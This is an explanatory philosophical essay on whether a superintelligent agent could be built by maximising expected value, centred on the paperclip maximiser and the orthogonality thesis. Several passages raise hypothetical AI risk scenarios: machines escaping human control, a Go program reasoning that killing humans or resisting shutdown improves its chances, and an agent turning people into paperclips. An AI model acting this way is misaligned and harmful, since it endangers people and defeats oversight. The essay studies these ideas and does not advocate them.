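# Can a superintelligent agent be built by searching for actions with high expected value?

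## What does it mean to build an agent by searching for actions with high expected value?

A superintelligent agent is a system that acts in the world and far exceeds the best humans at predicting and planning in almost all domains. One proposal for building one comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose when the results are uncertain. The designer picks a quantity, and the system predicts how much of it each available action would bring about, averaged over the possible outcomes. The system then takes the action with the highest average.

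The quantity could be human welfare, a company's profits, or the number of paperclips in existence. Paperclips are the stock example, which *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) credits to work that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003. The example depends on paperclips being trivial. If someone could devote an enormously capable machine to making them, someone could presumably devote one to almost anything, so people could not tell from a machine's ability alone what it would do.

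### The parts and the formula

The agent needs a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. For a paperclip agent, the number can be a plain count. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, instead multiplies the number of paperclips by the seconds each one lasts, over the whole lifetime of the universe. The agent also needs a world model, which predicts the possible results of each action and their probabilities. It needs a search procedure, also called planning, that generates candidate actions and compares them. Finally, it needs a way to carry out the winning action, such as sending an order to a supplier or moving a robot arm.

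The search compares actions by their expected value, the average of the utilities an action might lead to, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the standard definition, and the agent's rule is to choose the action *a* that makes this average as large as possible:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

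The sum covers every possible outcome *o*. P(o | a) is the probability of *o* if the agent does *a*, and U(o) is the utility of *o*. "Arg max" means the action that makes the sum greatest. A maximiser is an agent that takes whichever action its search rates highest by this measure.

Suppose a paperclip agent has two options. It can buy wire, which yields 100 paperclips with probability 0.9 and none otherwise. Or it can build a machine, which yields 200 with probability 0.6 and only 20 otherwise. At one unit of utility per paperclip, the expected values are:

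- wire: 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90
- machine: 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 20 = 128

The agent builds the machine, even though the machine is more likely than the wire to disappoint. A second agent has the same information and makes the same forecasts, but the sign of its utility function is reversed, so each paperclip counts as −1. It scores the wire at −90 and the machine at −128, so it buys the wire. If it could also do nothing, for a score of 0, it would do nothing.

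Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes the choice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. At two units per paperclip plus a flat bonus of seven, the wire scores 187 and the machine 263, so the machine still wins. But the spacing of the utilities matters as well as their order, so a designer has to decide how much better one outcome is than another, not just that more paperclips are better. If outcomes of 0, 20, 100 and 200 paperclips have utilities of 0, 10, 95 and 100, more is still better, but the last hundred paperclips add only 5, and the wire beats the machine by 85.5 to 64.

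P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome supposing the agent does *a*, and decision theorists disagree about what supposing this involves. Evidential decision theorists treat the action as evidence and ask how probable the outcome is after learning that the agent performed it. Causal decision theorists ask what the action would bring about, holding fixed whatever lies outside the agent's control. The two readings agree in the case of wire and machines.

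The evidential and causal readings of expected value recommend different actions in Newcomb's problem. An agent can take a closed box alone, or take both it and a second box that holds a thousand dollars. A predictor who foresees either choice correctly 90 per cent of the time has already put a million dollars in the closed box if she expected the agent to take it alone, and nothing if she expected the agent to take both. If each dollar counts as one unit of value, the evidential reading gives an expected value of 900,000 for taking the closed box alone and 101,000 for taking both. On the causal reading, taking both is worth a thousand dollars more whether the closed box is full or empty, because the choice can't change what is already in it. Anyone specifying the agent fully would have to choose one of these readings.

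Most tasks take more than one step, so the search is over policies. A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does after every possible history of actions and observations. Suppose the paperclip agent can start a second project if its first goes badly. The policy of buying wire, then building the machine if the wire fails, has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 128 = 102.8. The policy of building the machine, then buying wire if the machine yields only 20, has an expected value of 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × (20 + 90) = 164. The agent uses the same formula for policies as for actions, but the number of policies to compare grows quickly with each added step.

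Making paperclips is the agent's final goal, which it pursues for its own sake. Wire and machines have no value of their own in these sums. The agent pursues wire as an instrumental goal, because wire helps it reach another goal.

### The goal as a free setting

The arithmetic seems to let a designer set the goal independently of everything else. Bostrom (2012) generalized this idea in *The Superintelligent Will* as the orthogonality thesis. It holds that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with almost any final goal. Bostrom's examples include an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and another that calculates digits of pi indefinitely.

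Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He deliberately leaves out good judgement about which ends are worth having. A paperclip maximiser can therefore be highly intelligent if it has these skills. If intelligence also required good judgement about ends, a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser might be a contradiction in terms.

He allows some exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong defends the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*, but says it is false if read literally. He restricts it to goals that don't essentially refer to the agent's own intelligence and aren't so complex that they would cripple the agent. For example, an agent could hardly function if its goal took five planets'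 worth of material to describe.

Yudkowsky's argument fits the formula most closely. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) asks the reader to suppose that we can answer the purely factual question of which actions would lead to how many paperclips. Given that, Yudkowsky writes, "a paperclip-seeking agent is constructed by hooking up that answer to motor output". The paper is a technical report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and is mostly about how fast a self-improving AI might gain in ability. Other work quotes the sentence, for instance *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (Luke Marks, 2024), which cites it as Yudkowsky (2013). MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications*, a short post from the same year as the report, also uses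 paperclip maximisers to present the orthogonality thesis, but it does not contain the remark about motor output.

The argument does not require the system to approve of paperclips. A factory owner, an environmental regulator and a paperclip maximiser could all use the same forecast of a factory's output, but only the maximiser would act on it in the way the formula describes. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on an explanatory website, divides the factual question into how many paperclips a given policy would produce and how to find a policy that would produce many. If aliens offered a million dollars for every paperclip, people could work on both questions without any special intellectual difficulty, while still attending to practical needs such as growing food. The article concludes that an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could work on them too. If Anyone Builds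 It's *Orthogonality*, part of the online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the same argument with tiny titanium cubes. It argues that for every mind that could make the cubes efficiently for pay, there is another possible mind in which the same calculations drive action directly.

Yudkowsky's argument depends on a system that can forecast the results of any plan it is given and can also find the few good plans among a vast number of bad ones. Forecasting alone would be remarkable, but the system would still need a way to find the good plans. He also assumes that the system has a usable concept of a paperclip, and that someone can rewire the connection between its forecasts and its actions.

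Armstrong acknowledges that the thesis is trivially true if a programmer writes the utility function into the agent as an explicit component, since the programmer can substitute another function. But many agents have no such component. His examples are neural networks, genetic algorithms (programs that improve by repeated variation and selection) and human beings, and he needs a separate argument for agents like these.

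### Five claims that are easy to run together

To ask whether someone can build a paperclip maximiser is to ask at least five things.

| Claim | What it means for a paperclip maximiser | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent | The agent involves no contradiction | A proof that great skill at planning rules out the goal |
| Specifiable | Someone could write it down in full, given unlimited computing power | Some part, such as the definition of a paperclip, that nobody could make precise |
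| Efficient | It could run on physical computers without a large penalty for its goal | A demonstration that pursuing paperclips costs far more computation than pursuing something else |
| Reachable | Methods people have or could develop would produce it | Evidence that every workable method produces agents with other goals |
| Likely | People will in fact produce it | Evidence that people will not want to, or will take care not to |

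The claims get stronger down the table, though not strictly. A determined team might build a maximiser that ran badly, which would make the agent reachable but not efficient. The wire example is relevant to coherence but barely to the other claims, because whoever does the calculation supplies the outcomes and probabilities by hand. The best-known attempt at a full specification is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an agent that maximises expected reward, but no computer can run it.

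Versions of the orthogonality thesis differ in how far down the table they reach. Arbital's weak form is that some possible agent pursues the goal of making paperclips, because that goal is tractable. In the strong form, the goal adds no difficulty beyond that of achieving it, which is close to the claim of efficiency. Neither form concerns what people will manage to build, so the article adds a separate proposition that at least one development method within human reach leaves the designer free to choose the utility function. This proposition could be false even if the strong form were true. If every training method anyone ever devised produced agents that seek praise, paperclip maximisers would still be possible, and even efficient, but nobody would know how to make one.

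Arguments about the danger from real AI systems need claims about what people can and will build. David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines a leading argument of this type by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The first of its six premises is that by 2070 it will become possible and financially feasible to build powerful AI agents, and the second is that there will be strong incentives to do so. Even if both are true, people could build many powerful agents without building any that work by maximising expected utility. Thorstad notes that many arguments in this area assume that artificial agents have goals and optimise them, often by something like maximising expected utility, and that this assumption may not be obvious.

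In the fourth footnote of the 2012 paper, Bostrom distinguishes what is logically possible from what is practically easy. He writes that the orthogonality thesis implies that almost any combination of final goal and intelligence is logically possible. It does not follow that it would be easy to give a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal, or one that respects humans, even for people who already knew how to build the intelligence. This caution applies to the goal of making paperclips as much as to the goal of being kind. Yet a few pages earlier, he asserts that an AI with a simple goal such as counting sand would be easier to create than one with human-like values. He may be right, but that is a claim about what designers can achieve, and the orthogonality thesis does not support it.

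Because of transitions like this one, critics often complain that defenders of the orthogonality thesis argue for a modest version, which is hard to deny, and then draw conclusions that need a more ambitious one. On the modest version, almost any goal can accompany high intelligence, so we can't infer that a machine will be kind because it is clever. On the ambitious version, knowing how intelligent an agent is tells us almost nothing about its goals. Since few of the imaginable goals are good for people, it would follow that a superintelligence will almost certainly have a bad one. The thesis's name adds to the confusion, because many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated".

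Armstrong's wording makes the two versions easy to confuse. He first claims that highly intelligent agents with almost any final goal can exist. For agents that people could build, he defends what he calls a still weaker thesis, that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on the final goals an agent could have. This is a modest claim about what is possible, but a reader who takes it as a claim about what to expect will think he argued for something much stronger. He advises AI designers only that high intelligence is not enough to guarantee good goals, so they must work carefully to instil the goals they value.

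The complaint is logically correct. A four-digit lock can take any of ten thousand codes, but it does not follow that owners choose them equally often. The same distinction between what is possible and what is likely weakens some attacks on the thesis. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the strict separation of intelligence from values unrealistic because the two evolved together in living things, but this bears on which agents are likely and does not show that others are impossible. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to how the word "intelligence" is used. The standard argument that AI threatens human existence combines the orthogonality thesis with the premise that superintelligent machines will escape human control. They find that the premise about control requires general intelligence, while orthogonality requires a merely instrumental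 kind. If they are right, the argument is invalid.

The complaint has less force against defenders who state the practical claim separately. In its discussion of titanium cubes, If Anyone Builds It grants that the thesis has no bearing on how hard it is to create an AI with a given objective. Its *Instrumental Convergence* makes both the claim about principle and a practical claim that superintelligences built with current methods can end up with an enormous variety of final goals, which researchers would find hard to predict or shape. Supporting the practical claim requires evidence about how training works.

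## Is an agent that maximises an arbitrary quantity logically coherent?

The claim that a paperclip maximiser is coherent needs no evidence about training. It requires only that the description of the agent contains no contradiction. Yudkowsky's remark about hooking up a factual answer to motor output already contains the main argument for it, which has four steps:

1. How many paperclips would follow from a given policy is a factual question.
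2. Which policies would score high on that count is a factual question too.
3. A system that answers these questions and acts on the answers needs no belief about what is good.
4. So no moral truth that the system learns need change what it does.

### Testing the steps

The word "paperclip" is vague, but vagueness doesn't turn a question of fact into a question of value. Anton Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, a comment on Arbital's article about the orthogonality thesis, asks whether a paperclip maximiser might stretch the definition once it learned that static electricity can hold sheets of paper together. A designer would have to settle such cases, which may be hard. Similarly, there is no exact number of mountains in Scotland until someone decides how high a mountain has to be, but after that surveyors can count them.

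An agent that is unsure of the future has to ask about the expected number of paperclips, so the answer also depends on what kind of probabilities the agent uses. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they could be objective chances or the agent's own degrees of belief. The expected number is a fact about the world if they are chances, but it depends partly on the agent's opinions if they are degrees of belief. Some opinions are unreasonable given the evidence, so good forecasting has to meet standards for weighing it. An agent can meet these standards without ranking any outcome as morally better than another.

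A limited agent also has to decide what to find out. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* stresses that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, and a system with no priorities would have no reason to study one thing rather than another. Arbital acknowledges that choosing experiments seems to require some ordering of better and worse. That ordering doesn't have to be moral, because the agent can rank its options by how many paperclips it expects them to produce. It can study electromagnetism because it expects better motors to make more paperclips, without being curious about electromagnetism.

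The formula for expected value shows why moral truths need not affect the agent. Suppose that its evidence so far is E, and that it then learns a moral truth M. It now chooses the action *a* that maximises

$$\sum_{o} P(o \mid a, E, M)\,U(o)$$

If M doesn't change the agent's forecasts about paperclips, this sum stays the same, and so does the choice. But M might change those forecasts. For example, on learning that theft is wrong, the agent might raise its estimate of how often people punish thieves, and buy its wire instead of stealing it. It would still be responding to a forecast about people, and it would steal the wire whenever it expected theft to yield more paperclips.

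This calculation holds the utility function fixed. Müller and Cannon quote the philosopher O. B. Vassend's remark that the formal theory also allows someone to update the utility function while keeping the probabilities as they are. So an agent could have a rule for replacing its utility function whenever it learned a moral truth. The argument from factual questions is compatible with such an agent, because its conclusion is only that an agent without the rule is also possible. To refute the argument, a critic would have to show that any agent with great skill at forecasting must have such a rule.

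Arbital gives two descriptions of what the maximiser is doing. In the first, it has values of its own, with "makes more paperclips" in the place where people have "is better". This raises the question of why such an intelligent agent can't see that human values are better justified. In the second, the agent consists entirely of answers to factual questions, so it has no view on whether human life has value, even if it dismantles a person for the atoms. On this second description, a paperclip maximiser would be no evidence for moral relativism, because it never considers what is justified.

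### Support from the space of minds, Hume and utility functions

Bostrom compares the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem vastly different, but their brains are nearly identical, so they are close together in the space of all possible minds. Arbital roughly estimates the size of this space. If it takes a million binary digits to describe a mind, there are 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible minds, and any claim about all of them has that many chances to be false. It is therefore rash to assume that every possible mind would find paperclips dull.

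The size of the space of possible minds doesn't by itself show that a particular kind of mind is possible. Geraschenko compares arguing from size to claiming that some integer has two different prime factorisations because there are infinitely many integers, when in fact none does. He suspects there are theorems showing that enough cognitive power restricts an agent's goals. Yudkowsky replied in the same discussion that the argument from size would prove too much if it stood alone. He values it for helping to break the habit of asking what AI will want, as if AI were a single new species.

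David Hume noticed that writers on morality move without explanation from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be. He thought that an "ought" never follows from an "is" alone. For example, "I ought to go outside" does not follow from "it is sunny" without a further premise, such as that people should get some sunshine. As Arbital points out, the case for the maximiser needs only the weaker claim that we can answer some questions without first settling what ought to be. Even a philosopher who thinks that facts about pain entail moral conclusions can accept this, because she can work out how much wire a warehouse holds before deciding what anyone should do with it.

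Hume's distinction between "is" and "ought" concerns which statements follow from which. It doesn't settle whether an agent that reached a moral conclusion would be motivated to act on it.

In the draft of his paper on the thesis, Armstrong argues that any goal can take the form of a utility function. A morality of strict rules, for instance, becomes a function that gives 1 to an agent that never breaks them and 0 to any other. He adds that any agent making a finite number of decisions maximises some utility function. One such function gives 1 to the exact sequence of decisions the agent makes and 0 to every other sequence.

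This shows that the maximiser's format allows any goal, but it shows little else. By the same method, a vending machine maximises a function that gives 1 to dispensing what the customer pays for. This doesn't imply that the machine compares expected values, or that it would find a cleverer way to sell drinks if someone made it more intelligent. In the published version, Armstrong argues instead that one can pair any measurable goal with a reward signal. The argument from factual questions is about a utility function that programmers write into the agent, not one that merely summarises its preferences.

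Armstrong also argues that anyone who denies the thesis must believe there is some goal G that no efficient algorithm could pursue. They must believe that a human society with strong motives, huge resources and a million years would fail to design one. He then imagines an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. If someone attached it to a human-level AI with goal G, the human-level AI could ask what each available action would lead to and take the one that served G best. Together they would form a superintelligent agent with goal G. Anyone who thinks such an agent impossible must therefore deny that one of the two parts could exist, or that someone could connect them. A critic's most promising reply is that nothing could answer questions so well without acquiring goals of its own.

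### Minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5

A sceptic may suspect that this reasoning would also show that some highly intelligent minds believe 2 + 2 = 5. Arbital concedes that some of the arguments have this fault, including the argument from the size of mind space and a crude version of Hume's point. On the crude version, something inside a mind causes it to judge that curing cancer is better than making paperclips, so a mind with different internal causes would judge differently. But something inside the mind also causes it to judge that 2 + 2 = 4, so the same argument would show that a mind with different internal causes would judge that differently too.

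The argument from factual questions is different, because agents use arithmetic to make forecasts. An agent that believes 2 + 2 = 5 will buy two coils of wire, then two more, and plan for paperclips that it doesn't have the wire to make. The mistake will get in its way whatever its goal. Changing the agent's utility function can change which action it chooses, but not its forecasts. Someone could clearly build a machine that prints "5" when asked for the sum and uses ordinary arithmetic for everything else, but it is doubtful that the machine believes 2 + 2 = 5, since it never relies on that answer.

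Agents also tend to correct their false beliefs but not their goals. An agent that thinks the sky is probably green but might be blue has a reason to check its sensors and change its mind if they show blue. A paperclip maximiser has no similar reason to base its desire for paperclips on a sensor reading, because it wouldn't expect doing so to produce more paperclips.

### Imagining an agent and constructing one

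Being able to imagine a superintelligent paperclip maximiser does not show that one is possible, because its description might contain a hidden contradiction. For example, people can imagine a mathematician who discovers the largest prime number, until they learn Euclid's proof that there isn't one.

We can construct a simple agent, rather than only imagine one, from a finite list of actions, a finite list of outcomes, a table of probabilities, and the number of paperclips in each outcome. Every expected value is then a finite sum, and at least one action has the highest value, so the rule "take an action with the highest value" involves no contradiction. The agent that chose between wire and a machine was of this kind. The same reasoning holds for longer finite lists, but infinite lists can cause problems. Arbital makes a similar argument about much more powerful agents, citing formulas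 for agents with unlimited computing power that can optimise any goal the designer picks.

But a superintelligent agent has to find the probabilities itself, including those about people, rather than take them from a table somebody else has filled in. A critic could look for the contradiction in how it finds them. In a comment on the Arbital article, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that the only robust argument for the thesis is that unbounded agents are probably orthogonal, and he thought even that "a bit dicey".

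### Would moral knowledge move the agent?

To predict people well, a superintelligence would have to know a great deal about morality, or at least about what people think of it. According to moral internalism, anyone who sincerely judges that an action is right necessarily has some motivation to do it. Externalists deny this. If internalism is true, and there are moral truths that a superintelligence would discover, the paperclip maximiser's intelligence might seem to give it moral motives.

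Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls a strong version of this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". It requires that an objectively true morality exists, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn it, and that any such agent that learns it will act on it. He doubts that all three claims are true but does not claim to refute them. He also describes a middle position, which he credits to Armstrong, that agents would move towards one of several goals as they became more intelligent. Designers would then have less choice over an agent's goals than under the orthogonality thesis, but more than if every agent ended up with the same morality.

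*Against Coercion* (2026) argues, more hopefully, that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is a decent chance that humans and AI will come to share moral values, whether or not the designers want this. The prediction applies only to an AI that is a genuine moral agent. But the paper also holds that moral agents can break moral rules, since otherwise nobody could praise or blame them. On that account, an agent could break a moral rule it knows, so moral knowledge would not be enough to stop a paperclip maximiser.

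The assumptions behind the objection each have substantial support among specialists. Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41 per cent of them accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 45 per cent towards externalism. These figures do not show how many held both realism and internalism, and Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists.

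However, most internalists defend a view that is too weak to rule out the maximiser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes a stronger view, which J. L. Mackie attributed to Plato, that knowing the good overrides every contrary inclination. Contemporary philosophers uniformly reject this view. They allow that other desires can defeat a moral motive, and many internalists make the motive depend on a further condition, such as being psychologically normal, which an artificial agent might not meet. An agent with a weak motive to be honest and an enormously stronger motive to make paperclips would still spend its time making paperclips. It would not be a perfect maximiser, though, because it could choose an honest plan over a dishonest one that would produce slightly more paperclips.

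Dung accepts a strong version of internalism for the sake of argument, and still finds no guarantee that a superintelligence would be moral. He considers amoralists, people who might write excellent papers on ethics and give good moral advice but feel no motivation to follow it. Internalists usually accept that such people could exist, but deny that they make genuine moral judgements. Internalism is therefore a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction that learning about morality will produce a motive. A superintelligence might announce that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. An internalist would say that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but that would not make it any less dangerous.

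Arbital argues that even if the maximiser doesn't truly understand morality, it is no less capable as long as it can predict with great accuracy what people will say and think about right and wrong. To show that the agent is impossible, a critic would have to argue that lacking this understanding would weaken its other abilities.

Bostrom discusses the same problem in terms of Hume's theory of motivation, on which a belief never moves anyone to act without a desire. Someone who believes that an antibiotic will cure her infection may take it because she wants to be cured, but the belief alone won't make her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges that this is probably still the dominant view, though prominent philosophers such as Thomas Nagel and Thomas Scanlon reject it. If Hume was right, moral beliefs could not move a paperclip maximiser that had no desire for them to work with.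 Bostrom gives three ways in which the orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong:

- The agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motivation that its beliefs produce.
- Even very high intelligence might not involve acquiring the beliefs that motivate by themselves.
- It might be possible to build a highly intelligent system so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to human beliefs and desires, and to make it pursue any given final goal.

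The argument that an agent's desires could override its moral beliefs fails only if moral beliefs are irresistible, as Plato thought, on Mackie's reading. It is harder to see how a system that understands people could lack moral beliefs, but it might know that people think theft is wrong without thinking so itself, just as an atheist can know what Catholics believe about the Mass. The alien system is closest to the one in the argument from factual questions, but if it has nothing like beliefs or desires, it may be unclear what it means for it to have a goal. Bostrom suggests the more neutral term "optimization process".

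### Does intelligence include judging one's ends?

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will come on a future Tuesday. He would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on a Wednesday, although when Tuesday comes he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on whether it is irrational, because the man could still be flawless at prediction and planning, which is what Bostrom means by intelligence.

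Müller and Cannon doubt that an agent would reason about its wider situation without also considering whether to pursue its goal. They imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People who worry about AI suppose that it could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking one. The program would be dangerous only if it considered more than moves on the board, and they see no good reason why its reasoning should then exclude the question of whether to pursue its goal. People, after all, sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

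Häggström replies that calling a thought "accessible" to an AI is ambiguous. It could mean that the AI can consider whether the thought is true, or that the AI can conclude that the thought is true. A superintelligence could consider any thought that people can. But intelligence also helps an agent avoid believing falsehoods, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. Häggström argues that, for an agent that cares only about winning at Go, "better" means "leads to more wins". The claim that keeping a promise is better, other things being equal, would therefore be false from that agent's point of view.

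This last step is hard to accept, because a superintelligence would surely know what people mean by "better" and could judge the claim in their sense. Dung's simpler answer is that the agent might be the best there is at working out what it morally ought to do, and not care. The orthogonality thesis is that intelligence is independent of final goals, not that it is independent of moral reasoning. Dung also discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's hypothesis that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence depend on each other. If Railton is right, an amoral superintelligence may be unlikely but would not be impossible.

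Häggström points out that an agent reflecting on its goals needs a criterion for comparing them. If a paperclip maximiser considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead, it will compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and by that criterion it will usually do better not to switch (whether a real agent would succeed in keeping its goal is a separate problem). The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why such an intelligent agent couldn't rise above this narrow view. Häggström answered that an agent that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found something worthier to do.

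Häggström admits that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals of this kind are possible, which the Moral Realism Tall Order would call into question. Defining a paperclip maximiser as an agent that never gives up its goal of making paperclips doesn't show that a superintelligence could be one. Showing that requires an independent argument, such as the one from factual questions.

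Müller and Cannon largely agree with Bostrom on this point. They accept that the orthogonality thesis is true of instrumental intelligence. They also accept that a superintelligent agent with only this kind of intelligence is possible, despite a "significant concern" that it would need to understand ethical reflection to understand the world. Their main objection is to the argument that such agents threaten human existence.

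### Which goals coherence excludes

If an agent's preferences go in a circle, no utility function fits them. Suppose it prefers wire to machines, machines to cash, and cash to wire. A utility function U would then need U(wire) > U(machines) > U(cash) > U(wire), which is impossible because no number is greater than itself. Such an agent is logically possible, since a short computer program could trade each item for the one it prefers for ever, but it would not be maximising any utility function over the three items.

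Geraschenko suggests that if the space of goals excludes circular preferences, it may also exclude others that we don't yet know about. Perhaps an agent will face further restrictions once it understands ideas such as symmetry. Yudkowsky replies that the arguments he knows of that rely on the orthogonality thesis still work if we consider only agents without circular preferences. The paperclip maximiser, at least, can't have circular preferences, because it ranks outcomes by the number of paperclips.

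A self-contradictory goal cannot be achieved, but an agent could still have one. Arbital gives the example of making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, which nobody could do even for an enormous reward. Armstrong remarks that an intelligence could have the goal of disproving a basic rule of classical logic. It would soon realise that it had to prove classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally tried to do. If an agent is certain that its goal is impossible, every action has the same expected value, so it has no reason to prefer one over another. If it is not certain, it may keep trying.

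Coherence also excludes some goals that specify the agent's reasons as well as the results. If an agent makes paperclips because it ultimately values them, it can't also satisfy the goal of making them for some other ultimate reason.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave conditions under which an agent's preferences fit the expected value formula. The conditions apply to preferences between gambles, which give each possible outcome a probability. Abram Demski, in an entry for the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, lists four of them. In plain words, they are:

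- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if B comes between A and C in the agent's ranking, there is some mixture of A and C that the agent likes exactly as much as B.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble with some chance of A to an otherwise identical gamble with the same chance of B.

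If an agent's preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The reverse is also true, so an agent that ranks gambles by the expected number of paperclips meets the conditions, as long as the expected numbers are finite. For example, with outcomes of 0, 100 and 200 paperclips, an agent that values every paperclip equally satisfies continuity because it is indifferent between 100 for certain and a 50 per cent chance of 200, with 0 otherwise. The agent with utilities of 0, 95 and 100 for the same outcomes also satisfies continuity, but it needs a 95 per cent chance of 200 to be indifferent.

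The conditions don't restrict what the agent cares about. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible can meet them, and so can one that wants none, or one that wants people to be happy. The conditions also don't require the agent to calculate utilities, since they concern only the pattern of its preferences. The probabilities are given in the description of each gamble, and the conditions don't explain how to find them.

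An agent can violate the conditions without contradicting itself. Suppose an agent cares about paperclips above all and uses staples only to break ties. It prefers one paperclip to one staple, and one staple to nothing. But it prefers any chance of a paperclip, however small, to a guaranteed staple, so no gamble between a paperclip and nothing is exactly as good as the staple. Its preferences violate continuity, but they are easy to understand. The conditions therefore don't show that every coherent agent is a maximiser, and whether capable agents must satisfy them is a separate question.

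Completeness, the requirement that an agent have a judgement about every pair of options, is also controversial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many hold that rationality constrains only the judgements an agent actually has. Most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that the gaps in an agent's preferences could be filled without breaking the other rules of rationality. A paperclip maximiser has no gaps if every gamble it faces has a finite expected number of paperclips.

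## Is there always an action with the highest expected value?

A paperclip maximiser takes the action with the highest expected number of paperclips, but sometimes there is no such action. Every option may be worse than some other option. The expected number of paperclips may also be infinite, or it may have no definite value. The agent's goal can be consistent in all these cases.

### Choices with no best option

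Suppose someone offers the agent *n* paperclips for any whole number *n* that it names. Naming a larger number is always better, so no action has the highest expected value, even though nothing is uncertain and every option has a finite value. A machine that can type at most 1,000 digits does have a best action, which is to type 1,000 nines. If it can type for as long as it likes, adding another digit is always better, so it never stops typing and never receives any paperclips.

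Even when utility is bounded, there may be no action with the highest expected value. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes an agent that can claim a single reward whenever it likes. Claiming it at step *t* yields 1 − 1/*t*, so the agent gets 0.5 at step 2 and 0.99 at step 100. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that always waits gets nothing, so no policy is optimal.

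The difficulty arises because the utility function is not continuous. With a continuous function, two histories that are the same for long enough have nearly the same utility. Here, an agent that has waited for a million steps could still end up with almost 1 or with 0. Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous and the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations at each step. For example, if a reward claimed at step *t* is multiplied by 2<sup>−*t*</sup>, its value is 0 at step 1, 0.125 at step 2, 0.083 at step 3, and less after that, so the agent should claim it at step 2.

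An agent could also settle for an option that no other option beats by more than a small margin. For example, claiming the reward at step 100 comes within 0.01 of anything the agent could achieve by waiting. Such an option always exists if utility has an upper limit. This doesn't help the agent that has to name a number, because whatever number it names, it could have named one that was larger by any amount.

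### Infinite and undefined expected values

Suppose the agent has an infinite list of hypotheses about what an action would do. Hypothesis *n* has probability 2<sup>−*n*</sup> and predicts 3<sup>*n*</sup> paperclips. The expected number is then

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} 2^{-n}\,3^{n} = 1.5 + 2.25 + 3.375 + \dots$$

Each term is 1.5 times the one before, so the total grows without limit. It passes 169 after ten hypotheses and 1.9 billion after fifty. Yet the agent has a 50 per cent chance of getting just three paperclips, and an 87.5 per cent chance of getting 27 or fewer.

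Now suppose another action would produce twice as many paperclips under every hypothesis. This action is better, but its total also grows without limit, so the agent can't tell that by comparing expected values. Even buying wire has an infinite expected value if it has a one-in-a-trillion chance of leading to this gamble. An agent that gives every action some such chance has no basis for preferring any action to another, including to melting down its own paperclips.

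The example is related to the St Petersburg game, which pays 2<sup>*n*</sup> units of utility with probability 1/2<sup>*n*</sup>. Theorems that guarantee a best action have to exclude such cases. For instance, *Utility Maximization Under Endogenous Uncertainty* (2025) proves that a best action exists under four assumptions, one of which rules out the St Petersburg game.

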